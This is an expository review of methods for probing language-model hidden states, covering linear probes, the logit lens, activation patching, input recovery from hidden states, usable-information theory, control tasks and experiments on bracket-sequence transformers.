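# Probing the hidden states of language models for notation and multi-step reasoning

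## Hidden states, probes and the difference between notation and reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To get from the input to a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which nobody designed to have particular meanings. Probing is a way to find out what information they contain. A researcher records the hidden states while the model processes many texts, labels each text with some property of interest, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers alone. If the probe succeeds on texts it has not seen, the hidden states carry information about the property.

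It is harder to tell what kind of information the probe has found. To evaluate "(2 + 3) × 4", most people would first compute 5, which does not appear in the expression, and then reach the answer, 20. Researchers who want to know whether a model works through a problem internally look for that 5, but a probe that has only detected the digits and brackets can appear to have found the 5 as well.

### From tokens to hidden states

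The models discussed here are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols. The split differs from model to model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, notes that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. If every symbol gets its own token, "(2 + 3) × 4 =" has eight.

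The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as additions. Without the normalisation steps, and with h for the vector at one position, they are:

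m = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

new h = m + feedforward(m)

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward network, which many papers call the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) train a small transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. In a model of that size, the eight tokens of the example produce 96 hidden states, or 73,728 numbers.

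Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the hidden state is the sum of the token's first vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so traces of a token can survive deep into the model. No single coordinate has to mean anything, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A probe therefore has to look for directions in the space, which means weighted sums over all the coordinates.

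Attention reaches only backwards, so a hidden state can't contain a value that depends on later tokens. The hidden state at "2" cannot contain the 5, because the "+ 3" comes later. The 5 can appear at "3" at the earliest, and the 20 at "4". After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

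### The linear probe

The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers. Their probe is a single formula:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is a hidden state, W a table of weights with one row for each class, and b a list with one constant for each class. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, which is the score for that class. A probe that reads a digit from 0 to 9 from a 768-number hidden state has 7,690 parameters. With only two classes, one row is enough, and the probe becomes σ(w·h + b), where σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses this form to detect hazards, with a separate probe at each layer. For a quantity such as 5, a researcher can also fit a linear regression, which outputs the weighted sum itself.

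Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct class. The model stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which measure without interfering. The training problem is convex, so a bad score can't be due to a poor local minimum.

A probe should be judged by its score on examples kept out of training. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, trains on 80% of its data and tests on the other 20%. A random split like this can inflate the probe's score. If "(2 + 3) × 7" is in the training set and "(2 + 3) × 4" is in the test set, the probe may have memorised that 2 and 3 go with 5. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) uses a harder test, holding out whole problem templates so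 that the probe is tested on kinds of problem it has never seen.

Researchers then repeat this for each layer, training a new probe each time. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. The later layers had no more information about the image than the earlier ones, because each layer works only with what the previous one passes on, but they had put it into a form that was easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as raw code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, the eight tokens of the example determine the answer, 20, before the model processes them, and a probe tests whether some layer has put that answer into a form that a weighted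 sum can pick out. Even a good score may not reflect anything the model has learned. In a small network for handwritten digits, untrained random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the method to two 2015 studies of word vectors. Arithmetic was also an early subject. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained what they called diagnostic classifiers on networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions.

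A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, cannot read some properties. A small nonlinear probe adds one hidden layer of its own between the hidden state and the scores, so it can detect curved patterns. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe read the results of arithmetic steps poorly, while a small network, a logistic probe and a circular probe did well. The logistic probe still uses a weighted sum for each class, so one linear form can fail where another succeeds. A probe with more capacity can also learn more of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

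### Scoring yes-or-no probes

For two-class probes, many studies report the AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for detecting whether the value inside the brackets is 5 gives these invented scores.

| Expression | Is the value in brackets 5? | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| (2 + 3) × 4 | yes | 0.9 |
| (2 + 6) × 4 | no | 0.6 |
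| (1 + 4) × 2 | yes | 0.4 |
| (3 + 4) × 2 | no | 0.1 |

There are four ways to pair a "yes" with a "no". The 0.9 is higher than both negatives, and the 0.4 is higher than the 0.1 but lower than the 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would get only two of the four expressions right. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can overstate how well a probe works on a new task. If every score rises above 0.5 but the order stays the same, the AUROC stays high, even though the old cut-off would classify every expression as "yes".

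### Copied, counted and computed

A researcher can train probes to predict different things from a model's hidden states for "(2 + 3) × 4". One is the symbol at a given position, such as the "+". The model received that symbol as input, so the probe needs only a copy of it in the hidden states.

Another property of the notation is bracket depth, which is 1 inside a single pair of brackets and 0 after them. *LSTMVis* (2016), a tool for viewing the hidden states of recurrent networks, defines it as a running count that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. No single token gives the depth, so the model has to keep track of earlier brackets, which is hard in a long nested expression. But the count doesn't depend on what the digits and operators mean, so changing every digit in the expression leaves the depth at each position the same.

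To get the value 5, the model must add, and to get 20, it must multiply a result it had to compute. Changing one digit usually changes these values. Rewriting the problem in words, as "add two and three, then multiply by four", removes the brackets but leaves the values the same.

Notation is whatever one can copy or count from the text: symbols, operators, bracket types, bracket depth, number formats and layout. Reasoning content is what one has to work out from the text, such as an intermediate value, a linking fact, the truth of a derived statement or the answer. Bracket depth counts as notation under this definition, but it lies between copying and computing, so a probe that finds it has found more than a stored symbol. An experiment can separate notation from reasoning content by comparing expressions such as "(2 + 3) × 4" and "2 + (3 × 4)". The first has an intermediate value of 5 and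 an answer of 20, and the second has an intermediate value of 12 and an answer of 14. Both contain the same symbols, so a classifier given only which symbols occur cannot distinguish them.

A probe can predict the 5 even if the model never added the 2 and the 3. If one direction in the hidden state grows with the first number and another with the second, a linear regression can weight both equally and output their sum, so the probe does the addition. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) ran LLaMA 3.2-3B on expressions with three numbers and two operators, much like the example. A linear probe predicted the intermediate value well from just after the first layer onwards. For the sums and differences in their set, stored copies of the numbers would be enough to produce that result. Merin controls for this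 by giving the same probe a bare list of the input digits and counting only how much better it does on the hidden states.

The same content can also change from reasoning to notation within a single text. A model may answer directly, or it may first write out its steps ("2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20"), which researchers call a chain of thought. Before the model writes the first 5, any 5 in its hidden states is reasoning content. Once written, the 5 is a token that later positions can copy. Pengmei and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without a chain of thought. When sorting three items that had not appeared in such problems before, the model that wrote out its steps was right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the model that answered directly.

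### Reading and changing hidden states without a probe

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point. *What do your logits know?* (2026) traces the technique to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. A later refinement, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues applied the original version to the 4,401 of 8,547 expressions that their model answered correctly. In 63.6% of these, the unwritten intermediate value was the top token in some layer between 16 and 27. A regression that adds up copied digits cannot explain this result, because the lens contains no trained probe. The figure would be more informative if compared with the rate at which an unrelated small number comes up. The model may also have used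 internal steps in the other 36.4%, since a hidden state can contain a value that the unembedding matrix doesn't map to the matching token, and the model could also reach 20 through a different step, such as 8 + 12.

Activation patching is a way to test how changing a hidden state affects a model's output. For example, researchers run the model on a source text, "(2 + 3) × 4 =", and a target text, "(2 + 6) × 4 =", whose answer is 32. They then rerun the target, replacing the hidden state at the closing bracket in one layer with the corresponding state from the source. If the output changes from 32 to 20, the source state contained information that the answer depends on. That information may be the sum, 5, or a copy of the 3, because the patch replaces the whole vector.

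Ablation removes part of the computation, usually by setting it to zero or to an average over many texts. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues zeroed the attention output of the first layer, the model got 95.7% of the expressions wrong, compared with 42.2% for the second layer. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. A failure like the one at the first layer shows that the model needs the part, but is weak evidence of what the part contributes.

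### Three questions for every result

Three questions about a hidden state can have different answers: whether it contains the information, whether a small probe can extract that information, and whether the model uses it. Merin's experiments include an example of each kind of mismatch.

One researcher tested whether probes could read a single digit, copied from a word problem, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On new kinds of problem, an ordinary probe's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.27 in four models, where guessing gives 0.10. Far more training data raised it to 0.52 at best. He also made ten versions of each problem that differed only in that digit, and subtracted their average hidden state from each version's hidden state to isolate the digit's effect. A probe on these differences had an average accuracy of at least 0.79 in every model. The hidden states therefore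 contained the digit even when the ordinary probe failed to read it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

Belinkov points out that early probing work largely took for granted that a model uses the information a probe finds. Ye and colleagues read bracket depth from the hidden states of a Gemma model with 82.0% accuracy, but the model scored 0.0% on the bracket task itself. They conclude that the model holds the right structure but fails to use it. This is plausible, but they took their depth labels from written reasoning steps, so the probe may have read a depth that the steps had already stated. Failure on the task is also less direct evidence about whether the model uses the depth information than an intervention would be.

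Merin did intervene on the hidden states, using Qwen2.5-7B and prompts that ask for the capital of the country in which a city lies, so that the model has to find the country without writing it. At an earlier position in the prompt, swapping only the part of the hidden state that encodes the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than swapping random directions did. At the last token, a probe could read the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire hidden state there did not change the answer. The model used the country encoded at the earlier position but not the readable copy at the last token, so any claim about use has to specify the position tested.

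## Theory: what hidden states contain and what a small probe can extract

We can mostly work out mathematically, without experiments, what information a transformer's hidden states contain. Apart from what is lost to rounding, they contain everything in the input, and therefore everything that follows from it, including the answer to a problem the model cannot solve. Experiments are still needed to measure how much of this information a probe of a given size can extract.

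### Different texts have different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer gives no two texts the same hidden state. Write r(s) for the state at the last token of a text s, after the final layer. Then, with probability 1:

if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′)

Such a function is called injective. The probability is over the random initial weights, which must be drawn from a continuous distribution. The model must read from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Its components must be real-analytic, which means very smooth. The softmax qualifies, but the common activation function relu(x) = max(x, 0) does not, because it has a kink at zero. Training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

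The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts, for instance by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token at which the texts differ. Random starting weights therefore avoid collisions, where both texts produce the same state. Gradient steps almost never map a region with volume onto a set with zero volume, so training does not produce collisions either. Someone could still create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

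Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible texts, so the case against collisions rests mainly on the theorem, which applies to weights of unlimited precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately and points out that it doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common.

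### Recovering the text

If no two texts share their hidden states, the states determine the text. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text from the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. SipIt can work one position at a time because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

1. Start at the first position with an empty text.
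2. Append a candidate token to the text recovered so far, run the model, and compare the resulting state at this position with the observed one.
3. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. If not, try another candidate, using gradients to pick likely ones early.
4. Stop when every position has a token.

Given the hidden states for "(2 + 3) × 4 =", SipIt tries single tokens until "(" reproduces the first state, then tries continuations of "(" until "2" reproduces the second. For eight tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it needs at most 400,000 trials, although there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of that length. It works with noisy states as long as the error in each is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying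 candidates in random order took 3,890 seconds.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, approach the same problem by gradient descent. They put a placeholder vector in place of the unknown token and adjust it until the model's hidden state at that position matches the target. They then find the nearest real tokens, test them in order of distance, and keep the first that reproduces the target state. They used the last-layer states of GPT-2 small on ten-token texts, some from Wikipedia and most from C4, a collection of web pages.

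| Source of texts | Maximum steps per token | Candidates considered | Texts tested | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the final jump to the larger number of candidates. But the step limit also doubled, and in a separate test, 2,000 steps with the old 2,000 candidates already gave about 84%. In their direct comparison on 100 texts, SipIt recovered 100% at 0.65 seconds per token, while their method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

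In the run with 450 texts, the gradient method got 542 tokens wrong. Of these, 417 began with a space, and most of those were very common words. The most frequent errors were "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The starting vectors of common words lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to a neighboring word. Punctuation was the second-largest group of errors, while the method did better on digits and names. SipIt recovers commas from the same kind of hidden states, so these errors don't show that the states had lost them.

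### A single vector at finite precision

Both methods use the full matrix of hidden states, with one vector per position, but a typical probe gets only one vector. The theorem also covers the single-vector case, since it concerns only the last token's hidden state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Rounding also matters more for a single vector. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that transformers usually run on 16- or 32-bit numbers. A hidden state of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has 12,288 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. Beyond roughly 820 tokens, there are more possible texts than states, so some texts must share the same state.

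For certain texts, the final states become indistinguishable much sooner. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with the same sequence after one more repetition of its last token. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. They may never become equal in exact arithmetic, so this does not contradict the injectivity theorem. In a real model, the difference eventually drops below what the number format can represent, and the model has to respond identically to both. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and at about 300 digits it started to answer "one". That fits the theory, though a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the states had merged.

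On more ordinary texts, von Strauss found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a modest number appeared, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs to separate moved closer together as the texts got longer.

Short arithmetic problems are far from these limits, but numbers may be hard to recover for another reason. *TIDE* (2026) measured the distance between hidden states for sentences that differ in a single token, in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. When that token was a number, the states stayed close together even in the final layers, where the states for other kinds of token had separated. This seems to conflict with the good recovery of digits from GPT-2. But the models differ, and an exact search can use a tiny difference that a probe trained on a few thousand examples would miss.

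Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a separate network to recover prompts from Llama 2 Chat's next-token probabilities. These probabilities determine the model's final hidden state up to a linear transformation, so inverting one step of output amounts to inverting one hidden state. The network recovered 24.3% of held-out prompts exactly from one step, and 51.1% from 64 steps, or 64 hidden states. On prompts from a different source, the one-step figure fell to 3.2% for coding tasks and 1.5% for conversations. An inverse almost certainly exists for nearly all of these prompts, but it is hard to learn from examples.

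### Why presence is too weak a test

Suppose the hidden state h determines the text x, so that x = g(h) for some function g. The answer y to an arithmetic problem depends only on the text, so y = f(x) for some function f. Then:

y = f(g(h))

The hidden state determines the answer. In this sense, the last-token state for "(2 + 3) × 4 =" contains the 20 whether or not the model can multiply. This is true even of an untrained model, because the theorem also holds for random starting weights. All the arithmetic is in f, which the person applying the formula has to supply. The same applies to facts, since a function from cities to the capitals of their countries exists even if the model has never learned any capitals.

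Information theory gives the same result in a more general form. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to state Y, and H(Y | X) is the number still needed by someone who knows X. The difference is the mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). The data-processing inequality states that for any function t:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so the hidden states as a whole can never contain more of it than the text does. If the map from text to hidden states is injective, the inequality also holds in reverse, and the two amounts are equal. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. Assuming that BERT's vectors are all distinct, ignoring rounding, they concluded that the vectors hold exactly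 as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Under these assumptions, a perfect probe would get the same score at every layer, whether or not the model had been trained, so the score would measure a property of English or arithmetic rather than of the model.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition so that it depends on who is doing the reading. They start from a set V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The set must include predictors that ignore the hidden state. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and the usable information, or V-information, is:

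H_V(Y | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[h](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y) = the same minimum for predictors that ignore h

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, it is proportional to R², the share of the variance that the regression explains. A researcher can estimate it by training an ordinary probe and subtracting the probe's cross-entropy on held-out examples from the cross-entropy of the best guess without the hidden state. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates are reliable when V is not too complex for the amount of data.

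The data-processing inequality no longer holds for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a reader who cannot break the code, the message contains almost no usable information until it is decrypted. A model's layers can also create usable information, as Alain and Bengio illustrated with their photograph of a lion.

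### A worked example with XOR

Let a be 1 if the first of two whole numbers is odd and 0 if it is even, and define b the same way for the second. The sum of the two numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd. The function XOR ("exclusive or") computes this, because it is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the hidden state is h = (a, b) and all four combinations are equally likely.

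A linear probe reads a perfectly by putting all its weight on the first coordinate, and b by putting it all on the second. For a XOR b, logistic regression computes σ(w₁a + w₂b + c), and its loss is lowest when all three parameters are zero and it outputs 0.5 for every input. At that setting, its errors are +0.5 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and −0.5 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). These sum to zero over all four cases, over the two with a = 1, and over the two with b = 1, so the slope of the loss is zero for every parameter. Since the problem is convex, no other setting does better. The probe's cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin flip, so the usable information is zero, even though the mutual information is 1 bit because a and b determine the answer.

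No other linear rule gets all four cases right either. Let s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c, with a positive score meaning "odd". The rule would need positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) equals s(0, 0) + s(1, 1), since both are w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and a sum of two positive numbers can't equal a sum of two negative ones. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, since "odd if a + b > 0.5" fails only on (1, 1). So a linear rule can reach 75% accuracy even when the usable information for logistic regression is zero.

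A small probe with two hidden units solves the problem completely:

| a | b | relu(a + b) | relu(a + b − 1) | relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

But the hidden state holds only copies of a and b, so the probe has computed the XOR itself. If a later layer computes the XOR and stores it, so that h = (a, b, a XOR b), a linear probe can read it off the third coordinate. The information usable by a linear probe then rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. The two-unit probe scores perfectly at both layers, so its accuracy would not show the change.

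Using a linear probe doesn't rule out this problem, because the probe can still add numbers itself, as with the 2 and the 3 in the previous section. A layer with enough random ReLU units can also make XOR linearly readable by accident, which is a reason to run the same probe on an untrained model.

### Control tasks and description length

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much a probe can learn by itself. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe has to recognize the word and memorize its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older recurrent model that produces word vectors, for 45 parts of speech.

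| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and it is almost as accurate on random labels as on real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Less training data and a penalty on large weights also made probes more selective, but dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, did not do so consistently. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suspect that word identity is easier to access in the first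 layer. In arithmetic, one could give every pair of numbers a random "sum", so that 2 and 3 always go with 8, and test whether the probe learns these as easily as the real sums.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the random labels have to control for the shortcut a researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed when patched. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

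*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. It tested a method that trains a prompt instead of a classifier, and the method reached 74.48% on random labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, since a hidden state that identifies the word also determines any label that depends only on the word.

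Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by the effort it takes to reach its accuracy instead of by the accuracy itself. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p then takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far before each new block. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

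On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the messages encoding these labels took 96 and 515 kilobits respectively. On the word vectors below that layer, which ignore context, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still needed a longer message (302 kilobits against 173). A second version of the method, which includes the probe's weights in the message, gave similar results. Voita and Titov also found that message lengths, unlike accuracy, were stable across ten probe settings.

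Both methods detect memorisation, so neither would show that the XOR probe computes a simple step itself. The probe has nine parameters and learns its rule from a handful of examples, so its message would be short. It could not memorise random labels for thousands of words, so it would look selective.

### The dispute over probe capacity

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for small probes. They hold that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. A probe's cross-entropy is always at least as high as the true H(Y | h), and the gap measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones, so a better probe has a smaller gap. On this view, limiting the probe is an arbitrary choice that makes the estimate worse, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a hidden state that encodes it. They also see no reason to penalise a probe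 for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

Instead of a control task, they propose a control function c, which removes something from the hidden state. The gain is the information lost in the process:

gain = I(h; Y) − I(c(h); Y)

In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, c replaces BERT's vector for a word in context with the word's fixed fastText vector. BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than fastText's in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was zero or negative, although the data-processing inequality rules out a negative gain. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in every language but never above about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had too little data to come close to the ideal. Their figures therefore depend on what a particular probe could learn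 from a particular dataset, which is much closer to usable information than to the mutual information they set out to estimate. They nearly concede this, and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" properly.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replies that control tasks and control functions are more similar than they look. The error in each is the probe's shortfall on the real task minus its shortfall on the control. Either method works if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well.

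The definition by Xu and colleagues offers another reply, because it treats the choice of V as part of the question rather than a flaw in the measurement, but it doesn't settle which V to choose. Linear probes are a reasonable choice, since attention and the feed-forward network both begin by taking weighted sums of the (normalised) hidden state, so the next component can directly use whatever a linear probe can read. But the feed-forward network then applies a nonlinear function, and it could compute an XOR with two of its units. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model can't use the information.

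For studying reasoning, the control function is the most useful part of Pimentel and colleagues' proposal, provided the probe is kept limited. It compares what the same probe can extract from the hidden state and from the bare inputs. The two-unit XOR probe extracts the full bit from the inputs alone, so its gain from the hidden state is zero. A linear probe gets nothing from the inputs, so if it reads the XOR from the hidden state, the network must have done the step. Merin's comparison with a plain list of the input digits uses the same reasoning, but its result depends on what the list contains. XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe given a, b and their product ab would also get every case right.

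## Controlled experiments on brackets, operators and number formats

Researchers who generate their own test problems know the correct label at every position and can change the notation without changing the values. Bracket strings are the simplest place to start because they contain nothing to calculate.

### Bracket strings in two-layer models

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, which computer scientists call the Dyck language. Each closing bracket in such a string must match the last opened bracket that is still open. The basic models had two layers, one attention head per layer, and hidden states of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. Their strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. For the string "([{}])", two of the quantities that the researchers looked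 for are:

| After reading | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of stack | ( | [ | { | [ | ( | none |

Depth, the top of the stack and distance all count as notation. Depth is the number of brackets still open. The top of the stack is the most recently opened of these, so it determines which closing bracket may come next. Distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that the nesting forms. For example, the outer "(" and ")" are at distance 2, although four tokens stand between them.

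Sharma and colleagues judged the models by long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closing brackets that come at least 10 positions after their openers. The basic models scored between 98.2% and 100%.

The depth probe was a linear regression on the last layer's output. The distance probe was a matrix B, trained so that the length of Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ matches the distance between tokens i and j. The researchers also trained some probes on strings of at most 64 tokens and tested them on strings of at least 128. They trained others on strings with depth up to 4 and tested them on strings that reach depth 8 or more.

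| Quantity | Test strings | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Same kind as in training | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Depth | Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 |
| Depth | Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 |
| Distance | Same kind as in training | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Distance | Longer | 0.18 | −1.98 |
| Distance | Deeper | 0.19 | −1.18 |

A negative R² means that the probe's predictions are less accurate than guessing the average every time. Sharma and colleagues prefer the correlation, which measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the true values. They prefer it because the average depth rises from about 1 to about 5 on the deeper strings, and this shift inflates the errors. That is reasonable for depth, but the distance probe has a negative R² even on familiar strings, so their description of distance as "strongly decodable" is too strong.

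The top of the stack can be read from the attention weights without training a probe. At a closing bracket, the attention head in the second layer puts about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opener, compared with about 1.3% per position if the weight were spread evenly. This held for the longer and deeper strings. A logistic probe on the hidden states also identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy on all three kinds of string.

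### Removing directions and masking attention

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model uses depth or distance by removing the directions that the probe had found. If P projects a hidden state h onto those directions, the edited state is h − Ph. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Removing depth produced no drop on four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types or nesting up to 18 deep. In those models the depth probe worked well, explaining 71 to 89% of the variance, so this is a clear case of information that a probe can read and whose removal makes no difference. The results for distance, in models with 64 numbers per hidden state, were odder:

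| Directions removed | Drop in accuracy, distance directions | Drop in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the same number of the distance probe's directions, however many were removed. The probe apparently found a part of the space that the output hardly depends on, whereas random directions overlap slightly with every part. Removing 16 or more of the probe's directions also hurt performance, though the effect varied widely between runs.

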